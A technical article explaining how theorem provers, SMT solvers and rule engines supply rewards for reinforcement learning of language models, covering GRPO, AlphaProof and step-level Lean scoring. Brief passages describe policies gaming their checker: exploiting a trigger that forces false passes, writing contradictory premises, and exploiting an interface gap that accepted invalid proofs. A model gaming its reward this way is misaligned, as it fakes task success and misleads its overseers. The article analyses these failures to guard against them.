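# Using theorem provers and rule engines to check reasoning during reinforcement learning of language models

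## How reinforcement learning uses a symbolic checker

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model samples one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the high-scoring attempts more probable.

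For reasoning problems, the score can come from a symbolic checker, any external program that judges a formal expression by fixed rules. A proof assistant checks mathematical proofs, a logic solver can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a rule engine can work out what a tax code or a clinical guideline implies for a particular person. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, and anyone can inspect the rules the checker applies.

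Reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker belongs to a wider family of methods that practitioners call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most training of this kind checks only the final output, using a program that compares the answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. A symbolic checker can also judge the intermediate steps.

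### From a verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing its next output. A rollout is one complete response that the trainer samples from the policy. The reward is the rollout's numerical score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. Training therefore works with the advantage, meaning how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the trainer samples several rollouts for the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. The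 advantage of rollout *i* is then

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times and the checker passes only the first attempt. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

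The optimiser then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the change small, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction away from its value at sampling time. A second term penalises the policy for drifting from a frozen reference copy of itself. The trainer repeats the cycle with fresh rollouts over many thousands of problems.

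If all four attempts had failed, or all four had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0/1 rewards the strength of the update is exactly the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G for k passes among G rollouts, which is largest when the group splits evenly. A policy that solves a problem one time in four still produces a unanimous group of four about 32% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, so the example's advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO, another variant, discards unanimous groups and samples more. Neither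 change helps if the checker is so strict that the policy never satisfies it, because every reward is then 0 and the policy learns nothing, even if the checker is perfectly accurate.

The calculation above uses an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer or on the finished proof as a whole. Every token of the successful rollout receives +1.73, including the tokens of any faulty inference that did not spoil the answer, and every correct step in a failed rollout receives −0.58. Right answers rest on wrong steps often enough to be a concern. A process reward instead depends on the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second trained model scores each step, the trainer normalises the scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A symbolic checker can replace the second model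 wherever the steps can be put into a form it can process.

### What the checkers take in and return

A proof assistant such as Lean takes a formally stated theorem and a proposed proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean processes them. The theorem starts as a single goal, and the proof is a sequence of tactics, each a command that closes the current goal or turns it into simpler goals. For example, a tactic can split the goal "A and B" into the goals A and B. If the proof fails, Lean reports which tactic caused an error and which goals remain open.

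Tactics can be complex programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, a fully explicit piece of formal proof, which is checked by a small core program called the kernel. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel does "nothing other than check proof terms". A faulty tactic therefore cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of unknowns and a set of formulas about them, and searches for values that make all the formulas true. An example in Microsoft's guide to its solver Z3 declares a whole number *a* and a function *f*, then requires that *a* be less than 10 and that *f*, applied to *a* and "true", give a value above 100. Z3 returns "sat" if suitable values exist, and can display them. It returns "unsat" if none exist, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which is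 the case. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial page for another solver, cvc5, notes that formulas with quantifiers ("for every", "there is some") can cause "unknown" results.

A rule engine applies if-then rules to the facts of a case. The Dutch interior ministry, MinBZK, illustrates its own engine with a shop rule that gives 10% off if the customer is a member and the total exceeds $100. This engine runs forwards, applying every rule whose conditions hold and adding the results to its facts until nothing new appears. Other engines run backwards, starting from a question such as "does this person get a discount?" and looking for the facts that would settle it. OpenFisca, which the European Commission's Interoperable Europe site lists among its public-sector software, applies legislation to a household's circumstances and returns the taxes and benefits due. To use a rule engine as a checker,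 the trainer compares the model's answer with the one the engine computes.

### Testing an inference

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. To check this, the trainer gives a solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The solver then looks for a counterexample, which is an assignment of values that satisfies all of them. If one exists, the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid. If none exists, the premises entail the conclusion. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, another page of the Z3 guide, uses the same method to prove that implications can be chained: whenever p implies q, and q in turn implies r, p also implies r.

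Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, illustrate good and bad reasoning with an employee called Alex, whose case fits in three lines:

1. If Alex is an engineer, Alex has access.
2. Alex is an engineer.
3. Therefore Alex has access.

The solver receives lines 1 and 2 and the negation of line 3, "Alex does not have access". Line 2 makes "engineer" true, so line 1 makes "access" true, but the negation makes it false. No assignment satisfies all three statements, so the solver returns unsat and the step passes.

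The same illustration includes a faulty argument that Alex lacks access because managers have access and Alex is not a manager. The solver looks for a case in which the premises hold but Alex still has access. It finds one, with "manager" false and "access" true, and returns sat. The assignment is a counterexample (Alex might have access for some other reason, such as being an engineer).

If the premises contradict each other, no assignment satisfies them, so the solver returns unsat whatever the conclusion. A policy that can choose or translate its own premises could therefore pass every test by producing contradictory ones, unless the trainer also checks that the premises are consistent.

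### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never passes a bad step, and complete if it passes every good one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The solver test is sound for entailment as long as the solver has no bugs and the trainer treats "unknown" as a failure. Treating unknowns as failures makes the test incomplete, because some of them will be valid inferences.

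Real checkers both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based programs that compare mathematical answers with a key were correct. However, these programs accepted only 86 to 93% of the correct answers, mostly because of formatting and notation. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58% of the correct answers. A language model acting as judge erred more towards accepting wrong answers, passing 33.6% of them on one mathematics benchmark. A rule-based program passed none of the wrong answers on that benchmark but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

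For training, unsoundness (passing wrong responses) is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the average learning signal by 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate, so a checker with rates of 5% and 20% still delivers three quarters of the signal. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is far from universal. Errors can do much more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, reported in the survey, the checker wrongly passed responses that contained the trigger "python", and the policy's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. A policy cannot exploit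 false rejections in this way; it can only lose reward for good responses or learn to avoid forms that the checker fails to recognise.

Soundness is relative to a formal statement. Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem somebody meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. When a program must first translate ordinary language into a formal statement, translation errors add to these problems.

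### Where the checker sits

A reasoning transition adds a new fact to those accepted so far. In the Alex example, the starting state S₀ contains the two premises. The step "Alex has access" moves from S₀ to S₁, which contains the premises and the new fact, and a later step may build on all three. Much reinforcement learning of language models ignores these transitions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes conventional training as a process in which the prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends.

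Once the steps are distinct, a designer can choose where to put the checker. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) sorts symbolic methods by whether they run during inference, validate translated steps or add feedback to training data. These methods can be sorted more finely by what happens to a bad step.

| Place of the checker | Fate of a bad step | Effect |
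|---|---|---|
| Before the policy chooses | The policy cannot select it | Forbids |
| At the entry to the accepted facts | It stays in the text, but no later step can rest on it | Forbids its use |
| After each step, as a score | Its own tokens lose advantage | Discourages |
| After the whole response, as a score | The whole response loses advantage | Discourages |
| During generation, answering calls | The policy reads the verdict and may revise | Informs |
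| Before training, as a filter | The example drops out of the data | Discourages, indirectly |

The idea of removing bad moves in advance comes from robotics and control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed a program they called a shield between a learning agent and its environment. In one arrangement, the shield lists the safe actions before each choice. In the other, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Neither requires changing the reward. The shield has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so it needs a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) showed that a range of possible transition probabilities is enough. They proved that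 their shield is sound, meaning every policy it admits is safe, and complete, meaning it admits every safe policy, with both properties here applied to whole policies.

The counterpart for text is grammar-constrained decoding. Before the model samples each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Every output that finishes is then well-formed, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states as a theorem. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the method does not guarantee that the output's meaning is correct or that the output finishes.

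The mask also distorts the policy's output distribution, because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose the policy gives its first token a 90% chance of being A and a 10% chance of being B, and the grammar allows both. Only 1% of the policy's continuations after A are well-formed, compared with 90% after B. Among the policy's well-formed outputs, about one in eleven therefore begins with A. The masked process still starts with A 90% of the time, and must then finish with a continuation to which the policy gave a very low probability. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to correct this distortion. It samples rollouts under the mask, so that every one is valid, and rewards those to which a frozen copy of the model assigns a high probability and from which that copy can reconstruct the input. Scores on its three tasks rose by an average of 9.8 points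 over greedy decoding under the same mask.

A mask can enforce logical validity as well as grammar. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gives the model access to a tool that works out which logical inferences are valid next and limits generation to those. While the tool is active, invalid inferences have zero probability. This is the strongest control any of the six places offers, but it is available only where a program can describe the valid next steps in advance. If the mask is removed after training, the model can again generate invalid inferences.

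The second place for a checker in the table is less familiar. In Zhang and colleagues' PROOF-R1, the policy writes its steps freely and labels each one with the earlier facts it uses. A solver tests the steps in order. A conclusion that fails is not added to the accepted facts, and any later step that cites it also fails. The policy can still write a bad step, but a proof that relies on it will not be verified. An incomplete checker is especially harmful here, because wrongly rejecting one conclusion also makes every later step that cites it fail.

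Scoring discourages invalid steps but does not block them. Kim and Yun have Lean score each tactic during training, and they state that Lean's feedback changes the reward but not the transition. The next state is the old text with the new tactic added, whether or not the tactic was valid. A negative advantage lowers the probability of an invalid tactic without bringing it to zero. Scoring the whole response gives even less precise feedback, but it is convenient. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, check every step and then give the whole response one score. They wait until generation has finished because frequent calls to an external prover interrupt the parallel work of the graphics processors and slow training drastically.

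Some systems let the policy call the checker while it is still writing, despite that drawback. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a model to express a problem in SMT-LIB, the input language that solvers share, submit it to Z3, interpret the output and repair its formulas if necessary. The policy can use the output to correct a bad step before it commits to an answer, but training doesn't require it to do so unless the reward also depends on what the solver returned.

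A checker can also filter training data before the policy's training begins. VeriCoT, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, keeps reasoning traces that a solver has validated and turns them into examples to imitate and preference pairs. *Sequent-Prover* filters its training traces in a similar way and contrasts the successful ones with failures. Filtering takes little compute because the solver runs once per example, and it doesn't delay generation. But the examples stay fixed while the policy changes, so the solver doesn't check any new mistakes the policy starts to make.

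## AlphaProof: the proof assistant as the training environment

If a checker only scores or filters a model's text, the model can still build on a bad step. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, prevents this by making Lean the environment in which the model acts. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning. Lean computes the goals that follow each tactic, just as the rules of chess determine the position that follows each move.

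Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the arrangement in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the text that Lean displays partway through a proof, listing the open goals and the hypotheses available for each. An action is a tactic, which the network writes as a string. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the next state or an error. The network can write an invalid tactic, but Lean returns no new state for it, so it cannot become part of a proof. In Kim and Yun's training, by contrast, an invalid tactic stays in the text and the policy continues from there.

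### A small proof

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search. One of its example theorems states that n is less than 2n for any natural number n greater than 0. A short proof follows.

| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | n > 0 → n < 2n |
| `intro h` | n < 2n, given h: n > 0 |
| `cases n` | 0 < 2·0, given h: 0 > 0; and k+1 < 2(k+1), given h: k+1 > 0 |
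| `apply h`, on the first goal | k+1 < 2(k+1), given h: k+1 > 0 |
| `linarith`, on the second goal | none |

The first tactic adds the condition n > 0 to the hypotheses under the name h. The second creates one goal for n = 0 and another for n = k + 1, since every natural number is either 0 or one more than some natural number k. In the zero case, 2·0 computes to 0, so the goal is 0 < 0, which is the same as h (h is false here because n > 0 rules this case out). `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, closes the other goal. If the network had tried `apply h` immediately after `intro h`, Lean would have returned an error, because h is 0 < n and the goal is n < 2n.

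### Search and reward

AlphaProof searches for such a proof instead of writing it from top to bottom. It samples several tactics for a state, six in parallel in the settings Hubert and colleagues list, and Lean runs them. Each tactic that works adds a branch to a search tree. At any state, one successful tactic is enough, but if that tactic creates several goals, AlphaProof has to close all of them.

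The same network also estimates how many tactics each open goal still needs. The search passes these estimates back up the tree and uses them to pick a promising tactic to explore next, with some allowance for tactics it has rarely tried. Among the goals that a tactic leaves open, it works first on the one estimated to need the most tactics, because the tactic is useful only if all of those goals can be proved. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move before the opponent replies, AlphaProof runs a single search per theorem, so it can return to an early state and sample new tactics there.

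Goals can be proved separately only if they are independent. A proof of 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity gives the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, with m not yet chosen. Choosing m = 7 would make the first goal provable but the second impossible to prove, so Kripner and Straka keep such goals together in one node of the tree.

Each tactic gets a reward of −1, so a finished proof scores minus its length. Where the proof branches, only the longest branch counts. The proof in the table uses four tactics but scores −3, because the last two are on separate branches. `linarith` can also prove n < 2n directly after `intro h`, and that proof scores −2.

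Lean checks that a step is valid but not that it helps, so useless steps accumulate unless the prover is pushed towards short proofs. In one representative run, Kripner and Straka had to discard 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the path. Their prover used 30 tactics to prove that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and three remained after a simplification program deleted the redundant ones.

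### Eighty million statements

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Hubert and colleagues pretrained it on 300 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics, according to the supplement to their paper. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the states and tactics from each successful search went into a store of training examples, and the network learned to produce those tactics and to predict how much of the proof remained. This is closer to imitation than to GRPO, because the network imitates successful searches by a slightly earlier version of itself, and a failed search supplies no tactics to imitate.

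Mathlib contains far too few theorems for training at this scale, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean (autoformalization). The model produced about 80 million formal statements from about one million problems because, as *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, it generated several distinct versions of each problem.

Many of those translations were presumably wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a well-formed mathematical statement that the network can train on. The statement may be false, but AlphaProof spends half its attempts trying to disprove what it is given. A disproof is a Lean proof of the negation, so it supplies training examples too.

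A scheduling program, the matchmaker, chooses which statements to attempt. It gives a weight of 1 to statements with a mixed record of success and failure, 0.1 to those still undecided after repeated attempts, 0.001 to those the network proves reliably, and 0 to those already disproved. With these weights, the matchmaker avoids most statements that the network would always prove or always fail to prove, before using any compute on them. GRPO has difficulty with the same kind of problem, where every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. The search budget for a statement starts at 250 rounds and grows by 17% after each failure, reaching its ceiling of 16,000 after 27 failures.

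Kripner and Straka put the compute for AlphaProof's autoformalization at 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and for its main reinforcement learning stage at 80,000. NanoProof, which has 1 billion parameters and uses an existing collection of about 97,000 formal statements, needed less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total compute. It solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of formalized competition and undergraduate mathematics, but its creators acknowledge that it can't solve Olympiad problems.

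### Learning on variants of a hard problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model generates up to millions of variants of the problem, and the prover trains on these together with the original. Some variants drop a condition or generalise the claim. In the Lean community's online chat, Rute (2024) relayed further examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving the statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some bound. A proof of an easy variant may contain a trick that the full problem needs, and training on that proof makes the network more likely to suggest the trick.

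Nobody has to check that the variants are true or even relevant, because Lean checks any proof the search finds. Training can still use this reward on a problem whose solution no one knows.

The supplement gives the following solve rates on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main competition for school students.

| Method and compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
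|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The gains are large in algebra and number theory and modest in combinatorics. They also take a lot of compute, since 160 problems at the highest budget would use as much as the entire main training stage. The bottom row has a thousand times the compute of the second, so these figures alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from working longer. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), which describes a later prover, gives better evidence. Its own form of test-time training solved difficult problems that the model had failed to solve without it, using the same search budget.

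### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 IMO, which sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

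The systems worked under different conditions from the students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems began. Students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. AlphaProof also continued training during the contest, using variants of the problems.

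People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, but AlphaProof found the answers itself. An Olympiad problem often asks for all numbers with some property, and a Lean theorem has to state which numbers those are, so AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. The manual translation still matters for judging the result, because although a mistranslated problem is harmless in training, a mistranslated Olympiad problem would have meant three days of work on the wrong question.

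### What the kernel guarantees

Lean's kernel vouches only for the theorem as written, and even a careful formalization can depend on conventions that a mathematician wouldn't expect.

One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues print relies on a convention in Lean's library. The problem, from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, is to find the possible values for the sum of the squares of an infinite series of positive numbers that add up to A, where A is greater than 0. The answer is anything strictly between 0 and A². Lean's library gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so AlphaProof uses the fact that A isn't 0 to prove that the series converges.

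Suppose the translator had written A ≥ 0 instead. On paper the answer would stay the same, because no series of positive numbers adds up to 0 and no number lies strictly between 0 and 0. In Lean, however, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges and so has the "sum" 0, while the squares of its terms add up to π²/6. The formal theorem would be false although the informal one is true. Such errors do get into published collections. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of the Lean version of miniF2F by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found systematic discrepancies between the formal statements and the original problems.

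The guarantee also depends on the kernel running. Kripner and Straka connected their prover to Lean through a widely used interface whose older version did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel. Their prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. They print one of these proofs, which Lean itself rejects. A search tries whatever its environment allows, so it is likely to find a gap like this, and if nobody notices, training will reinforce the tactics that exploit it.

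As a repair, the interface's developers made it recheck the whole proof after every tactic, but the new check rejected valid proofs. Once a proof has split into branches, the branch the prover isn't working on always looks unfinished. Kripner and Straka check only the piece that each tactic adds, and then run every finished proof through Lean again without the interface.

### Other ways to train a prover

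Provers since AlphaProof have used Lean in different ways. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, train a model to write a whole proof without seeing Lean's goals along the way, and Lean checks the proof at the end. A drawback is that the model may never find a proof of a hard theorem, and then it gets no reward.

Ren and colleagues break hard theorems into pieces. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, first writes an outline in which each intermediate claim is a formal statement with its proof left blank. A smaller prover of 7 billion parameters then tries to fill each blank. If it fills them all, the pieces combine into a complete proof of a theorem that it could not prove directly. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of these proofs and fine-tuned the main model on them, together with the reasoning behind each outline. The intermediate claims also become training problems,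 much easier than the original theorem.

The main model then trains with GRPO on groups of 32 proofs per theorem. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, so completing a subgoal alone gets no reward. Early in training, a second reward penalises proofs that leave out lemmas from the model's plan, because proofs often departed from that plan. Because this second reward depends on structure rather than validity, it could penalise a correct proof that took a shortcut. Ren and colleagues found that it still improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts at each, and 82.4% with 32 attempts.

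Harmonic's Aristotle is closer to AlphaProof. It searches over tactics, with Lean supplying the states, and trains on the proofs it finds. But it starts from a pretrained large language model that reasons in ordinary language before choosing a tactic. In a second loop around the search, the model writes an informal proof, divides it into short lemmas and translates these into Lean. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list of lemmas based on which ones the search proved. Aristotle produced formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO.

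Two systems that wrote their proofs in ordinary language did as well that year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems and scored 35 points. A prover can therefore reach gold-medal level without writing in Lean, but someone has to grade its proofs. Former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and Google's result was officially certified.

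### Research mathematics in 2026

Marking a proof is much harder when the problem is new and the proof is long. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 research manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. When a proof is written in Lean, the kernel catches a sign error at once.

Many of the year's AI results came with Lean proofs. In January, Aristotle proved a conjecture listed as Erdős problem 728, after an exchange that also involved the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The proof existed only as Lean code, so people then had to work out an explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems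 in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. In these cases Lean certified finished work, which reveals little about how the companies trained the models or whether Lean supplied any of the reward.

In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu recounts that the disputes that followed were partly about credit and partly about whether the formal statement captured the informal one, neither of which the kernel can settle.

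The largest of these proofs came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Liu, Alpöge released the proof as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. The formalization is too long for anyone to read in full, but a mathematician who trusts the kernel can instead read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it rests on, starting with that of the zeta function.

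## Scoring each proof step with Lean

AlphaProof learns only from the tactics of successful searches, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gives each proof a single score of 0 or 1. Neither uses Lean's report of where a failed proof went wrong.

An earlier project, *RLSF* (2024), short for "Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback", turned error reports into rewards for individual tokens. It used PPO to train models on tasks that included writing C++ programs. A compiler lists the lines with errors, so tokens in those lines received a reward of 0 and tokens in correct lines received between 1 and 2. With a yes/no reward, every token in a program that failed to compile would have received the same score. A later version, *RLSF* (2025), describes the method more generally, for solvers, provers and algebra systems that can support a verdict with a certificate such as a proof.

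Lean's error reports do not always point to the mistake. Similarly, C++ compilers often report a missing semicolon on the following line, because that is where the text stops making sense.

Kim and Yun applied the idea to Lean proofs, using GRPO instead of PPO. Unlike AlphaProof's network, their policy writes a whole proof before Lean checks any of it.

### From an error log to a score

Lean parses a proof into a syntax tree in which every tactic is a node with a starting position. Some tactics contain others. For example, `have` introduces an intermediate claim and may contain its proof. Kim and Yun sort the tactics by starting position, which puts them in the order the policy wrote them, and then look up each one in Lean's error log. A tactic with no error counts as valid, meaning that Lean could apply it to the current goal, even if it brought the proof no closer to completion.

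Every tactic from the first error onwards counts as failed, even if Lean reports no error for a later one. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. They argue that the later tactics cannot be part of valid reasoning because the policy generated them as a continuation of invalid text.

This argument fits the way a language model writes better than it fits the logic of a proof. The earlier example proof, that n < 2n for every n greater than 0, splits into the case n = 0, which the condition n > 0 rules out, and the case n = k + 1. If the policy got the first case wrong and then proved the second correctly, the rule would mark the second as failed even though its proof is sound on its own.

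The scores are as follows:

- 1 for every tactic in a proof that Lean accepts
- −0.05 for a tactic before the first error in a failed proof
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and every tactic after it

To get the tactic's advantage, Kim and Yun subtract the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic:

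advantage of a token = outcome advantage of the whole proof + (tactic score − group success rate, if the token is the first in its tactic)

The first token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`. Kim and Yun single it out because the choice of tactic determines which goals come next, while the remaining tokens mostly fill in details.

### A proof that fails at the third tactic

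Suppose the policy writes four proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts one, a success rate of 0.25. One of the failed proofs has five tactics, and Lean reports an error in the third. As in the earlier GRPO example, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.58.

| Tactic | Treated as | Score | Tactic advantage | Total at first token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
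| 2 | valid | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 3 | failed | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 4 | failed | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 5 | failed | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

Training therefore also discourages the two valid tactics, only slightly less than the others. It discourages their first tokens more than plain GRPO would, since plain GRPO gives every token in the table −0.58. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) criticises outcome rewards for failing to credit the correct steps of partly successful solutions, and describes the scores of trained process reward models as noisy. Checking each tactic with Lean avoids this noise, but with these scores a correct step in a failed proof still gets no positive credit.

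A tactic's advantage depends mostly on whether the whole proof succeeded. Every tactic in the accepted proof has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, compared with −0.30 or −0.35 in the failed one. The location of the error changes the advantage by only 0.05. On an easier theorem, with a success rate of 0.75, the advantages in a failed proof would be −0.80 and −0.85, so the location would matter even less in proportion.

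The tactic scores matter more when all four proofs fail. Plain GRPO provides no training signal for such a group, but with a success rate of 0, the tactic advantages are −0.05 before the first error and −0.10 from that error onwards. Because these advantages are small and all negative, they can only push the policy away from the tactics it tried, even when a proof started well.

In Kim and Yun's theoretical interpretation, the ideal reward for a step tracks the change in the probability of finishing the proof. For example, a policy that needs five tactics and gets each one right 80% of the time has about a 33% chance of success at the start, 41% after one valid tactic and 51% after two. If the third tactic fails, the chance drops to zero and stays there. The ideal rewards would be roughly +0.08, +0.10, −0.51, 0 and 0. Kim and Yun's scores rank successful proofs above valid beginnings and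 valid beginnings above errors, as the interpretation requires, but they give the valid steps the wrong sign and penalise the steps after the error as much as the error itself. Kim and Yun present the interpretation as a guide to the design and do not claim that it guarantees the best policy.

### The training runs

Kim and Yun started with two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They drew 10,000 training samples at random from the STP dataset, which contains 3.26 million proofs. Because DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 initially wrote poor proofs, they fine-tuned it on 500,000 examples from the same dataset before reinforcement learning. Both models wrote at most 1,024 tokens of Lean code, with no reasoning in ordinary language. Training took less than a day on four GPUs. Scoring the tactics added almost no computation, because outcome-only training also has to run Lean on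 every proof.

The evaluation used the 244 test problems of miniF2F and the test problems of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one of the sampled proofs. With 64 samples per problem, training with both kinds of reward raised STP-Lean's score on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, while its score on ProofNet barely changed, from 19.1% to 19.0%. With 32 samples, the scores rose by 1.2 percentage points on miniF2F and 1.4 on ProofNet.

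The DeepSeek model gained less on miniF2F, rising from 57.2% to 57.8% with 64 samples. It also reached 57.8% when Kim and Yun used only the tactic scores. On ProofNet, it rose from 17.7% to 18.5%.

These are weak provers by current standards. Kim and Yun's best model with tactic scores reached 57.1% on miniF2F with 32 samples. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of nearly the same size, at 84.6% with 32 samples, though on a version of the test set with several faulty statements corrected. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 system, Seed-Prover, as solving 243 of the 244 problems, but it is less comparable because it used far more computation per problem. Kim and Yun leave open how to design rewards based on tactic scores for provers that reason at length before writing Lean.

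### How much the step scores contribute

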